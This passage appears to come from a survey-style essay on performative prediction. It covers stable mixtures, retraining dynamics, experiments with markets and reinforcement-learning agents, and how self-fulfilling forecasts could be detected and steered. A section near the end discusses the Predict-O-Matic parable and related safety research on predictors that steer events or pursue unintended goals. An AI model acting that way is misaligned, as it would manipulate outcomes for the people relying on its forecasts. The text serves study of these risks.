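
Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the hardness results by not requiring a single stable model. They ask whether all the models that a developer deploys over time, taken together, fit the data those models produced.

They measure this by regret, here the gap between the developer's total loss and that of the best single model in hindsight. If the developer deploys θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_T and zₜ is the data point recorded under θₜ, the regret is

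R_T = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

Both sums use the same records. An algorithm is *no-regret* if R_T/T shrinks to zero whatever the data turn out to be.

A *stable mixture* is a set of models, each with a probability of being the one in use, that no single replacement would beat on the data the whole set produces. If μ is the mixture, then for every model θ′,

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with θ from μ and z from D(θ).

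The mixture is δ-stable if this holds to within δ. When μ contains only one model, the definition reduces to that of a stable point.

Farina and Perdomo prove that if a deterministic algorithm has regret R_T after T rounds, the mixture that gives equal weight to all T models is R_T/T-stable, on average over the randomness in the data. The mixture's expected loss minus that of any fixed θ′ is the average of the expected differences in each round. Because each zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), the recorded differences equal the expected ones on average. The mean of the recorded differences is at most R_T/T, so the same bound holds for the mixture.

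The proof holds however strongly the model affects the data, even if the data change discontinuously as the model changes. No-regret algorithms keep their guarantee against an opponent who sees each model and then picks the worst possible data, and a population that reacts to the model can't do more damage than that. The comparison with θ′ uses only the recorded data, so it doesn't matter how people would have reacted to θ′.

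### The school's two forecasts

The school example has no stable forecast, but it does have nearly stable mixtures. Whether retraining finds one depends on which data the school uses. The table starts both procedures from a forecast of 0.30, and each round is a new year of students:

| Round | Forecast from latest year only | Who graduates | Forecast from all years so far | Who graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
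| 1 | 0.30 | everyone | 0.30 | everyone |
| 2 | 1 | nobody | 1 | nobody |
| 3 | 0 | everyone | 0.50 | nobody |
| 4 | 1 | nobody | 0.33 | everyone |
| 5 | 0 | everyone | 0.50 | nobody |
| 6 | 1 | nobody | 0.40 | everyone |
| 7 | 0 | everyone | 0.50 | nobody |
| 8 | 1 | nobody | 0.43 | everyone |

If the school uses only the latest year, its squared error is 1 in every round after the first. A constant forecast of ½ would have had an error of 0.25 on the same records. The regret therefore grows by about 0.75 per round, and the cycle between 0 and 1 is not a stable mixture. If the school fits all the data so far, its forecasts approach ½ and its average error approaches 0.25. For squared error and forecasts between 0 and 1, Farina and Perdomo's bound on R_T/T is (ln T + 1)/T, which is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. Their claim that retraining leads to stability refers to retraining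 on all past data.

Now suppose that the school alternates between forecasts of 0.50 and 0.49 each year. The average squared error is about 0.255, and the best constant forecast would have had an error of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within about 0.005. Over many years, the forecasts look right, since about half of all students graduate. But every student in a 0.49 year gets help and graduates, and no student in a 0.50 year does. Each student is given roughly even odds, even though the version in use that year has already determined the outcome. Neither version is stable by itself. For example, refitting to only the students from 0.49 years would give a forecast of 1.

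### What low regret guarantees

A stable mixture can also contain inaccurate forecasts even when accurate ones are available. Suppose the newspaper on the bank-run curve alternates between forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8. Runs then happen with probabilities of 0.158 and 0.821, so neither forecast is accurate. The mixture is still stable because its average squared error is 0.141, while the best constant forecast, about 0.49, would have had an error of 0.25. Any constant forecast does badly here because the two forecasts in the mixture produce such different outcomes.

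Treutlein and Hudson's finding that low regret requires accurate forecasts depends on a stricter comparison. They measure regret against a forecaster that may change its announcement every round and knows the probability f(pₜ) that the current forecast pₜ has produced, though not the outcome itself, so its best announcement is always f(pₜ). They prove that if the scores have bounded variance, and f and the expected scores are continuous over the forecasts used, then regret per round goes to zero if and only if the average of |f(pₜ) − pₜ| does. Almost all forecasts must then be close to the probabilities they produce, although they may keep moving between different self-fulfilling forecasts.

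The newspaper that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 fails this test because its average error stays at about three percentage points. The school also fails, as any forecaster in its place would, because every forecast there is wrong by at least ½. Forecasters can achieve low regret in Farina and Perdomo's sense in many more problems, but it guarantees less about each forecast.

However, if the loss is not convex, there may be no stable mixture of models, even approximately, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*. In their counterexample, the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², where z is the data point and θ is the model, so the loss is lowest for models far from the data. The data point always equals the deployed model, which lies between 0 and 1. For any mixture, switching to at least one of the models 0 and 1 would lower the average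 loss by at least ¼. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the general guarantee does not cover ordinary network training.

For convex losses, the same paper gives a method that needs far fewer deployments. This matters because a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. With gradient descent on a general convex loss, making δ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many deployments. The new method deploys a model near the middle of the remaining range of parameters, measures the average gradient on the resulting data, uses it to cut away part of the range, and repeats. It then calculates each deployed model's weight in the mixture. The number of deployments is roughly proportional to d log(1/δ) for d parameters, so making δ ten times smaller adds only a fixed number. Finding a single stable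 model, by contrast, can require an exponential number of refits.

If ρ is at most 1, the developer can also replace the mixture this method finds with a single model by averaging the parameters. This can fail if ρ is above 1. For example, an even mixture of the self-fulfilling forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 on the bank-run curve is stable, but a forecast of their average, 0.5, does not come true.

The regret argument also covers several developers who influence each other's data. If each developer has low regret on its own records, no single fixed model would have done much better on those records, regardless of how many developers there are or how strong their effects are. A similar guarantee holds when people remember earlier models, but only for the sequence of models the developer actually deployed.

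### Selecting a pattern

When retraining doesn't settle on one model, selection means which models it keeps deploying and how often. Low regret does little to determine either. On the bank-run curve, every mixture of the forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 is stable, whether the newspaper publishes the lower one 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. The proportions depend on the retraining procedure and the noise. For example, the newspaper that refits to ten banks at a time has its forecast in the lower basin most of the time.

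In the school example, the choice of training data determines how many students graduate. Suppose the school raises its cut-off to 0.7 and gives help whenever the forecast is below that. If it refits only to the latest year, the forecast still alternates between 0 and 1, and half of all students graduate in the long run. If it refits to all years so far, the forecast rises after each year with help and falls after each year without it, so it approaches 0.7. Since the forecast is the average of all past outcomes, the graduation rate also approaches 70 per cent. With a cut-off of 0.3, it would approach 30 per cent. When the school refits to all years, the staff who set the cut-off for giving help therefore also set the long-run forecast and graduation rate, perhaps without realising it.

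## What experiments with people and trained systems show

The bank run, petrol app and school examples all use assumed response curves, whose shapes determine how many forecasts can come true. Experiments can test whether real people and trained systems respond in the same way. To find several stable points, researchers have to run the same procedure from different starting points and check whether the results remain different. Showing that a forecast changes its outcome isn't enough, because that also happens with a response curve that has a slope of 0.5 and only one self-fulfilling forecast.

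### How groups of forecasters adjust

When a game has several equilibria, different learning rules can predict that players will reach different ones. *Selection Dynamics, Asymptotic Stability, and Adaptive Behavior* (Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio, 1994) compared two such rules in an early laboratory test. Under the best-response rule, everyone switches at once to whatever would have been best in the previous round, as in full retraining. Under the inertial rule, behaviour changes gradually, as with a small step size. The inertial rule predicted more accurately which equilibria people reached.

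A later experiment in Amsterdam varied the direction of the feedback. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, asked 78 people, mostly students, to forecast the price of a good for 50 rounds. They divided the participants into 13 markets of six people each. In six of the markets, a high forecast led producers to supply more, which lowered the price:

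price = (20/21)(123 − average forecast) + noise.

In the other seven, a high forecast led traders to buy, which raised the price:

price = (20/21)(3 + average forecast) + noise.

The participants did not know these equations. They earned up to half a euro per round, depending on how accurate their forecasts were.

Both kinds of market have a single equilibrium price of 60, and their feedback slopes, −20/21 and +20/21, are equally strong. If everyone had forecast the previous price, which corresponds to full retraining, both would have approached 60 at the same rate, halving the gap about every 14 rounds. But with negative feedback, the price fluctuated widely at first and in most markets settled near 60 well before the tenth round. With positive feedback, participants agreed with each other almost immediately, usually after one round, but the price swung slowly around 60. In two of these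 markets, it was unclear whether the price would ever settle there. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues conclude in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009) that market behaviour depends largely on the sign of the feedback.

Gradual adjustment would explain much of this difference. If people move their forecasts halfway toward the latest price, each round multiplies the error by about 0.02 under negative feedback but by about 0.98 under positive feedback. The slow swings require something more, such as a tendency to extrapolate. If everyone expected the latest price change to repeat, the price would move around 60 in waves lasting about 29 rounds, each half the size of the one before. Heemeijer and colleagues fitted simple rules to the forecasts and found that participants tended to use similar rules.

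Almost all participants earned close to the maximum, even in markets where the price was far from the equilibrium of 60. If everyone in a positive-feedback market forecasts 70, the price is about 69.5, so the forecasts look nearly perfect. With negative feedback, the same forecasts produce a price of about 50.5, and everyone immediately sees the error. So when positive feedback is almost strong enough to create several equilibria, people learn very little from their errors about where the only equilibrium is.

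Each market had only one equilibrium, so the experiment cannot show selection between several. It does show that two groups can remain apart for dozens of rounds even when they have the same equilibrium. Unlike a retraining pipeline, the experiment had six people who made separate forecasts and could change their method at any time.

### Music markets with separate histories

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The website randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so large differences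 between the worlds had to come from chance and the visitors' influence on each other.

Different songs became hits in different worlds. The song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The songs that these visitors liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the others could finish at almost any rank. The outcomes were even less predictable when the website listed the songs in order of popularity instead of in a grid.

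The download count on this website plays a role similar to a forecast's, although it is not one. It suggests to visitors which songs they will like and changes what they download, and their downloads then update it. Early luck had lasting effects, as it did with the police department's urn. But Salganik and his co-authors did not restart the worlds from chosen rankings, so they could not test which rankings would sustain themselves.

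Salganik and Watts (2008) came closer to such a test in *Leading the Herd Astray*, a further experiment with 12,207 participants. They let real download counts build up and then, in some worlds, inverted them, so that the least popular song appeared most popular. New downloads then changed the counts as usual. This is similar to giving two identical populations different starting models and then retraining both on what people do.

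For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the best songs gradually regained their popularity, so the inverted ranking as a whole did not sustain itself. Song quality acted somewhat like the stable signal in Hardt's analysis, moving the counts back toward what listeners would have chosen independently. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

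These results are good evidence that a starting ranking can affect later behaviour, but weaker evidence that several rankings are stable. A song that was still too popular at the end might have stayed that way or might have been slowly losing its advantage. With feedback as strong as in the Amsterdam markets, that advantage could take dozens of rounds to fade even if there were only one stable ranking.

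### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender. They used 18,357 real credit records, about 45 per cent of which came from people who had defaulted. Each record had ten features, and applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they had. The lender predicted default with logistic regression, and applicants responded by shifting these features to

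x − εθ,

where θ is the model's weights on the three features and ε controls how strongly applicants react.

For small values of ε, full retraining settled in a few rounds. For large values it did not settle, and in a version with two features the models oscillated. Repeated gradient descent showed the same pattern but took longer to settle.

The theorems were only a rough guide to where retraining would fail. Their condition for full retraining to converge required ε to be below a threshold of at most about 0.027, and 0.01 was the only tested value that met it. No tested value met the condition for repeated gradient descent, but that method still converged when ε was small.

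The failure at large ε also depends on the lack of an unpenalized intercept in the training objective that Perdomo and colleagues report. Such an intercept is a constant added to every applicant's score and exempt from the penalty on large weights. All applicants shift their features by the same amount, so the differences between them do not change, and the intercept could cancel the shift completely. Full retraining would then settle after at most two refits, however large ε was.

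The credit records are real, but the applicants' reactions are simulated. Applicants change their features but not whether they default, so a high forecast cannot cause a default and fulfil itself. Unless the user turns on a memory option, the code, part of the software package WhyNot, also returns applicants to their original features before they react to each new model. Earlier models therefore have no lasting effect on the population, unlike in Dong and Ratliff's hiring simulation.

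In the two-feature version, retraining always started from the model that best fitted the original records, so the experiment did not test whether a different starting model would have led to a different result.

### Agents that learn from their own choices

The clearest experimental evidence that starting points matter comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose choices determine the data from which they learn an internal code. These experiments test the same kind of dynamics, but the feedback runs through the agent's choices and internal code rather than through a published forecast.

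In the basic task, the agent chooses one of two branches, S or E. The environment then activates two of three features, and the agent must reproduce their values. Its code has only two dimensions, so it cannot keep all three features fully separate. If two features share a direction in the code, the agent cannot tell them apart when both are active. Branch S never activates features 1 and 2 together, and branch E never activates features 2 and 3 together.

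An agent that mostly chooses S therefore learns to let features 1 and 2 share a direction. This does no harm on S but causes errors on E. Suppose there is no noise, and the base reward is 0 for S and 0.5 for E. With the code it learns from S, the agent earns 0 on S and −0.5 on E, so it keeps choosing S. If it switched to E for long enough to relearn its code, it would earn 0.5 there.

Let p be the probability of choosing E, and let gᵢⱼ measure how much features i and j overlap in the code, from 0 for completely separate to 1 for a shared direction. Apart from a constant, the average error on the agent's own data is

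p g₁₂ + g₁₃ + (1 − p) g₂₃.

When p is small, overlap between features 1 and 2 adds very little to the average error, although it causes large errors whenever the agent chooses E. If p is below about 0.382, the best code gives features 1 and 2 the same direction. Above about 0.618, it gives features 2 and 3 the same direction. Between these values, the overlaps change gradually.

Shi and colleagues prove that this loop has two attracting policies, always S and always E, whenever the base rewards differ by less than 1. They call such a loop *bistable*. The agent settles on always E only if its initial probability of choosing E is above a threshold. This threshold lies between 0.382 and 0.618 and falls as the base reward of E rises. When E's base reward is 0.5 higher than S's, the threshold is about 0.436, so an agent that starts by choosing E 40 per cent of the time would end up never choosing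 it, even though E yields more reward once the code has adapted.

The proof assumes that the agent refits its code perfectly before each small change of policy. Shi and colleagues tested the prediction with codes learned from samples, running 35,100 simulations with 39 starting values of p. When the code had the form the theory assumes, the measured dividing points were within 0.007 of the predicted ones. A code with three dimensions instead of two could keep all the features separate, and none of the 11,700 runs with it ended at the worse policy.

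They then trained neural networks with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. The networks learned from rewards alone, with an advantage of 0.15 for E. Agents in one group initially chose E with a probability of about 0.05 and those in another with a probability of about 0.9. A lower limit on both probabilities ensured that every agent kept seeing some data from each branch. Each run lasted 819,200 episodes, and the internal code had either 2 or 64 dimensions:

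| Dimensions of the code | Initial probability of E | Agents that ended up favouring S |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 96 of 100 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 of 100 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0 of 100 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 0 of 100 |

With two dimensions, the starting policy almost completely determined the final one. Agents that started with a preference for E also earned an average of 0.131 more per episode. With 64 dimensions, the starting policy did not affect which branch the agents preferred. Both codes were tested with the same number of trainable parameters, so parameter count does not explain the difference.

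In another experiment, all the agents began with the same policy, choosing E half the time, but their codes had been trained on data from different branches, S or E. The tasks had 16 or 32 features, and the codes had two or four dimensions. In every setting, all 80 agents moved toward the branch their codes had been trained on, 40 toward S and 40 toward E. So two agents that behave identically at first can end up with opposite policies because of what they learned earlier.

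The PPO result calls for caution, partly because Shi and colleagues ran two pilot studies first and both failed criteria they had set in advance. In the second pilot, 28 of 30 agents became trapped, but the sample was too small to meet the statistical threshold. They then ran the final experiment once with new random seeds. It shows that the starting policy matters for these networks, but it used only two starting values, so it doesn't locate the dividing point.

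The dependence on the starting policy may also disappear in longer tasks. In a four-stage version, agents could exit early for an immediate reward or continue toward a final one. Continuing was worth less than exiting for all 60 agents with two-dimensional codes and more for all 60 with 64-dimensional codes. This was true for all three initial policies tested, so capacity affected which option was worth more, but the starting policy apparently did not.

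### Feedback in deployed systems

Researchers have many plausible examples of deployed models that influence their own data. Perdomo and colleagues list fraud detection, crime prediction, product recommendations and online games that adjust a computer opponent's strength to the player's record. They argue that feedback would arise naturally in each case, but they do not measure it.

In *An Engine Not a Camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) directly measured how the arrangement of search results affects clicks. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results for people who had agreed to use it. Because the changes were random, differences in clicks showed the effect of the arrangement rather than the quality of the results. They analysed tens of thousands of clicks and found that a search engine can substantially redirect traffic by changing the order.

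Whether this feedback creates several stable rankings depends on how the search engine uses the clicks. In a made-up example, page A gets 40 clicks per hundred searches in first place and 15 in second, while page B gets 30 and 12. If the engine ranks pages by raw clicks, whichever page starts on top stays there, because A on top gets 40 clicks to B's 12, and B on top gets 30 to A's 15. If the engine instead compares the clicks pages get in the same position, A ends up on top regardless of the starting order. The browser experiment measured the effect of position on clicks, but it did not retrain a search engine on the results.

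The evidence of feedback is less direct for language models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn them again from what users write. They simulated this loop and analysed records of real conversations with GPT models. Diversity in the conversations dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts.

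But a new version can also attract different users or change what people use the model for, and either could reduce diversity without any change in beliefs. The records cover only one sequence of GPT versions, so even if the feedback is real, they can't show whether a different first model would have led to a different set of common beliefs.

In medicine, *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how good accuracy can hide a harmful effect. In one example, a model predicts survival for cancer patients. Fast-growing tumours shorten lives but also respond best to radiotherapy. If doctors withhold radiotherapy from patients with a poor forecast, the patients who would have gained most die sooner. The model still correctly ranks them as likely to die earlier, so its measured performance doesn't get worse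 and may improve.

Their result is a mathematical analysis of when this can happen, and it was not measured in hospitals. A small extension shows how two stable forecasts could arise. Suppose that 40 per cent of a group of patients survive with treatment and 20 per cent without it, and that doctors treat everyone whose forecast is at least 30 per cent. A forecast of 40 per cent leads to treatment and comes true. A forecast of 20 per cent leads to no treatment and also comes true. Hospital records collected under only one of these forecasts would not show that the other is also stable. To establish that both exist, researchers would need evidence on how doctors use the forecast and how well the treatment would work for patients who do not get it.

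### What a direct test would need

No published experiment appears to have run the same live retraining pipeline from several starting models to see whether the final models differ. The inverted music markets showed counts to real people but did not retrain a model. The PPO experiments retrained a model from different starts, but in an artificial environment where no population responded to forecasts.

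A direct test would need several populations that do not influence each other, such as separate towns or groups of listeners. Researchers would randomly assign each population a starting model, then use the same training data rules, step size and release schedule for all of them. Each starting model would have to go to several populations, because sampling noise alone can make retraining settle on different forecasts, even when the populations and starting models are identical.

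The test would also need a comparison group in which models make forecasts that nobody sees or acts on, because neural networks can end up making different forecasts even without feedback.

The trial might have to be long. With a feedback slope of 20/21, as in the Amsterdam markets, full retraining needs about 47 rounds to reduce the gap between two forecasts to a tenth, which would take nearly four years if developers retrained the model monthly. Researchers who stopped after one year would still find about 56 per cent of the original gap and might wrongly conclude that the forecasts were settling on two different values.

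A shorter test works when the forecast is a single probability and the response curve is continuous. If the event happens less often than predicted after a low forecast and more often than predicted after a higher one, the curve crosses the diagonal upward between them, so there are at least three self-fulfilling forecasts.

The starting forecasts should not be too close together. On the bank-run curve, forecasts of 0.55 and 0.65 produce runs with probabilities of about 0.538 and 0.660. Researchers would need about 14,000 independent outcomes under the lower forecast and 17,000 under the higher one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between each forecast and the resulting probability at the 5 per cent significance level. With forecasts of 0.4 and 0.75, they would need only about 900 and 2,900.

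It would be unethical to publish alarming forecasts about real banks to see whether depositors panic, or to assign borrowers or patients to harmful forecasts. Music recommendations are a more realistic place to start, since a service could give separate groups of listeners different starting models, and the worst result would probably be that people hear songs they dislike.

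## Whether this is a choice, and how it can be detected and steered

If a music service ran such a trial and its groups of listeners ended up with different hits, people would probably say that the algorithm had chosen the hits. They could mean any of three claims:

- the outcome depends on the procedure;
- the procedure favours some outcomes systematically;
- someone, or the trained system itself, aims at an outcome.

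The outcome depends on the procedure if changing one part of the procedure, while keeping the population the same, changes the final forecast more often than chance would explain. The petrol app meets this condition because deploying every five days instead of every four makes a shortage four times as likely. But that does not show that the app leans toward shortages.

A systematic lean in retraining should persist when the population changes or the labels are reversed. In the restaurant model at full influence (k = 4), where 55 per cent of restaurants would survive without that influence, adding a penalty with δ = 0.25 pulls the forecast toward 0. Retraining then ends at a survival forecast of about 2 per cent from every start, and nearly every restaurant closes. If the same code forecasts the probability that a restaurant will *close*, the penalty pulls that number toward 0 instead, and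 about 98 per cent of restaurants survive. This procedure therefore leans toward whichever outcome the developer does not label as the event. On the curve of Dong and colleagues, 77 per cent of starting forecasts lead to 1, but this lean comes from the population and not from retraining, because the same share would lead to 0 on the mirror image of that curve.

Evidence of an aim is harder to get. An agent that aims at an outcome should change what it does when its usual route stops working. Without the penalty, a restaurant forecast that starts at 0.50 rises to 0.983. If local conditions get worse, so that only 45 per cent of restaurants would survive without the model, the forecast falls from the same start to 0.017. A developer who wanted the restaurants to stay open would respond by starting above the dividing point, which has moved from 0.45 to 0.55, but retraining makes no such adjustment.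 If a trained forecaster still reached the forecast that keeps restaurants open after researchers repeatedly moved the dividing point, that would be some evidence that it was aiming at their survival. This test is worth running when training accidentally rewards influence, because a lean toward predictable outcomes is not enough to show an aim.

### Decisions that nobody treats as choices

Engineers can determine which forecast comes true when they choose how often to release a model, whether to keep the data from before launch, how large to make each batch, or whether a column records survivals or closures. They usually make these choices based on cost or convenience.

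King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call it a *process mistake* to treat something as fixed when one's own work influences it. A credit-scoring agency makes this mistake if it treats a person's riskiness as a fact to discover, although its score affects what the person pays for loans. The mistake also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a default, since neither the agency nor the lender intended it. The agency can reply that it only made a prediction, and the lender that it only acted on what it expected to happen.

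Common management advice makes this worse. King and Mertens cite a business article that recommends separating statisticians from the managers who use their results. In the article's example, analysts at an industrial company forecast how many workers would be available and gave managers a simple display of the staff they needed and the actions to take. If those actions changed how many workers turned up, neither group could easily notice. Statistics has a similar division. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* describes the standard view that one should first predict as accurately as possible and only then decide whom to help, and points out that accurate forecasts of unemployment can be self-fulfilling under this arrangement.

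### Whether it is better if nobody chooses

Treutlein and Hudson think it is safer if nothing optimises which self-fulfilling forecast is selected. They prefer a forecaster trained with a stop-gradient to one that maximises its score by influencing the outcome. The stop-gradient forecaster's reports match its beliefs, which gives people better information, and it does not steer toward a forecast that scores well. They grant that the forecast it reaches depends on the starting point and the details of the search. They also think the safest forecasters would predict only what they cannot influence. They therefore claim only that a stop-gradient forecaster could be safer if there is a single self-fulfilling forecast and it is safe, or if one picked at random is likely to be safe.

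A system can search for a self-fulfilling forecast without any retraining. Treutlein and Hudson describe a system in which one part proposes a forecast and another predicts what would happen if the system published it. The forecast and the predicted outcome match only when the forecast is self-fulfilling. If the system searches for a match before publishing anything, an investigator will have no series of deployed models to examine.

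*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, in which a forecasting system ostensibly set up to maximise accuracy ends up interfering with the world in unintended ways. It does so partly through self-fulfilling forecasts and partly by making events easier to predict. A predictor could come to steer events even without a reward for influence. If the training data include many rounds in which outcomes followed forecasts, a capable predictor might learn where such sequences end and forecast that end point immediately. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge a related risk, that a model trained with the right incentives may pursue a different goal when it makes new kinds of predictions.

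Stuart Armstrong, who has studied AI systems restricted to answering questions, argues that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. He imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks it to predict the gift. The donor then rewrites the cheque for one pound less than the prediction, but never less than £0. The only accurate prediction is £0, which leaves the charity with nothing. If the donor instead gave one pound more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction would be £2,000,000. The amount of the original cheque does not affect the result in either case.

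Hardt is far more optimistic and expects suitably controlled retraining to recover signals that do not depend on the model. His formula shows where he and Armstrong differ. Armstrong's donor ignores the original plan completely, so the feedback slope is exactly 1, and without limits on the gift Hardt's formula gives no stable point either. If the donor instead gives £1 less than the average of the planned £1,000,000 and the predicted amount, the slope is 0.5 and the only accurate prediction is £999,998. If the plan has a weight of just 1 per cent, the accurate prediction is still £999,900. So if the response is linear, even a small weight on the original plan can keep the accurate prediction close to the planned gift.

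Armstrong expects most real donors to be less perverse. He worries more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. An owner who reads that a profitable company will make no money next year may conclude that something is badly wrong and close it, which would make the forecast true. This kind of response is unlikely to vary linearly with the forecast.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to the discretion a forecasting system has when several answers would each come true if announced. He argues that the system could learn to exploit any rule it uses to pick one. He does not object to the influence of forecasts itself, because people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced.

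Much of this disagreement is about facts. Experiments could test how strongly people respond to forecasts, whether the response is nonlinear, and whether a forecaster trained without a reward for influence stays indifferent to outcomes. The rest is about values. Treutlein and Hudson count honest reports as a benefit, but a charity that receives nothing may care little that the forecast of £0 was honest. King and Mertens would object to a selection that nobody can be held accountable for, even if it turned out well. A ranking that reflects a signal independent of the model is not necessarily good either, since a platform may not want to serve people's independent preferences.

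### Inferring the feedback from successive models

An accuracy check cannot detect any of this, because every self-fulfilling forecast passes it. King and Mertens describe such cases as "errors without error signals". An investigator has to look at how the forecast changes, or at what happens when people do not see it.

Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to predict where retraining will end, if the response is a straight line and stays the same over time. Suppose full retraining without a penalty produces forecasts of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.68. The forecast rose by 0.10 and then by 0.08. On a straight line, each change is the slope times the previous change, so the slope is 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. The remaining changes would be 0.064, 0.0512 and so on, which add up to 0.32. Retraining will therefore end at 0.68 + 0.32 = 1.0.

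In general, for forecasts p₀, p₁ and p₂,

b = (p₂ − p₁)/(p₁ − p₀), and the stable point is (p₁ − b p₀)/(1 − b).

With a penalty δ, the true slope is (1 + δ)b, and a similar formula recovers the stable point of the unpenalized problem. The method works even if retraining moves away from the stable point, as long as the slope is not exactly 1. Hardt suggests that a developer can stop after two rounds of retraining and deploy the stable point directly.

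That would be a mistake on the curve of Dong and colleagues, where full retraining from 0.25 leads to 1. The table applies the formula to each successive set of three forecasts, using unrounded values:

| Forecasts used | Estimated slope | Estimated stable point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.250, 0.276, 0.333 | 2.15 | 0.227 |
| 0.276, 0.333, 0.449 | 2.04 | 0.222 |
| 0.333, 0.449, 0.647 | 1.71 | 0.169 |
| 0.449, 0.647, 0.867 | 1.11 | −1.28 |
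| 0.647, 0.867, 0.982 | 0.52 | 1.11 |

The first estimate is very close to a real self-fulfilling forecast, but that forecast, 0.227, is the dividing point between the two basins. If a developer deployed the estimate, sampling noise would determine which basin retraining ended up in. The estimated slope is one warning sign, because a slope above 1 means that retraining moves away from the point. The later estimates are another, because they would all agree if the relationship were a straight line, but here they vary and end up outside the range of possible probabilities. A developer should therefore repeat the calculation after each round before relying on it.

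Noise is also a serious problem. If each new model in the first example is fitted to 1,000 outcomes, chance typically shifts the estimated slope by about 0.2, enough to move it from 0.8 to 1, where the formula gives no answer.

The calculation also fails if the world changes for other reasons, as Hardt points out. Suppose the forecasts have no influence, but an improving economy raises the event's frequency to 0.60 in one round and 0.68 in the next. Retraining produces the same three forecasts, and the formula again gives a slope of 0.8 and a destination of 1.0, although the true slope is zero. We can't tell these two explanations apart from the forecasts alone without further assumptions about how the economy changes.

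### Holdouts and trial deployments

A *randomized holdout* can separate the effect of the forecasts from that of economic growth. The developer hides the forecasts for a random group of cases and compares their outcomes with those of the rest. Economic growth affects both groups, but the forecasts affect only the cases where they are shown.

If the restaurant model has settled on a 2.7 per cent survival forecast, the developer could hide the forecasts for 20 randomly chosen restaurants from lenders and landlords. About 11 would survive, whereas at a 2.7 per cent survival rate probably none or one would. If the model has instead settled on 98.3 per cent, then for every 100 restaurants whose forecasts are hidden, about 43 would close that would have stayed open with a visible forecast.

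A difference between the groups is evidence that the forecasts influence survival, but not that retraining could settle on a second forecast. Finding no difference also proves little. If exactly half of the restaurants would survive without the model and it forecasts 50 per cent, visible and hidden restaurants survive equally often. Yet the slope at that forecast is 2, so after a slight change, retraining would push the forecast to one extreme or the other.

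The two groups must also not affect each other. If lenders move their money from restaurants with hidden forecasts to those with good forecasts, the first group no longer shows what would happen without the model. The developer would then have to hide the forecasts for whole towns.

A forecast can also change how an outcome is recorded without changing the outcome itself. In King and Mertens's example, a teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may set harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more, or may mark the same work more generously. Similarly, extra patrols can raise an area's recorded crime rate even if people there behave as before. To tell the difference, someone who has not seen the forecasts should measure the outcome in the same way for groups with different forecasts.

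In a 1968 study, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described an experiment of this kind at an American elementary school. They picked about 20 per cent of the children at random and told their teachers that a test had identified these children as likely to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, across the school as a whole, the named children had gained more on an IQ test than the others. Because the forecasts were assigned at random, this difference is evidence that they influenced the children's gains. The experiment did not follow repeated rounds of forecasts and results, so it could not show whether high and low expectations would each have kept confirming themselves.

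To look for a second destination, a developer deploys different starting forecasts and checks whether outcomes fall above or below each one. In the restaurant example, testing a mildly pessimistic forecast does more harm than testing a very pessimistic one, because a smaller shortfall takes more restaurants to detect. If the forecast is 0.42, then 39.2 per cent of restaurants survive. The developer would need about 2,400 restaurants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this shortfall at the 5 per cent significance level, and about 1,450 of them would close. If the forecast is 0.30, only 19.8 per cent survive, but about 150 restaurants are enough to detect the larger shortfall, and about 120 of them would close. Either trial would be very hard to justify to the owners.

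### Steering toward one forecast

The most direct way to steer is to choose the starting model, which requires knowing roughly where the dividing points are. The two-step calculation helps here because it finds a nearby dividing point instead of the forecast where retraining ends up. From a start of 0.40, the restaurant forecast falls to 0.354 and then 0.276. The formula then gives a slope of about 1.7 and a stable point of 0.463, close to the true dividing point of 0.450. A developer who wanted restaurants to survive could relaunch the model at 0.60, from which retraining leads to 0.983. This assumes that lenders respond to the new forecast as if they had never seen the old ones, which they might not do after two years of rising closures.

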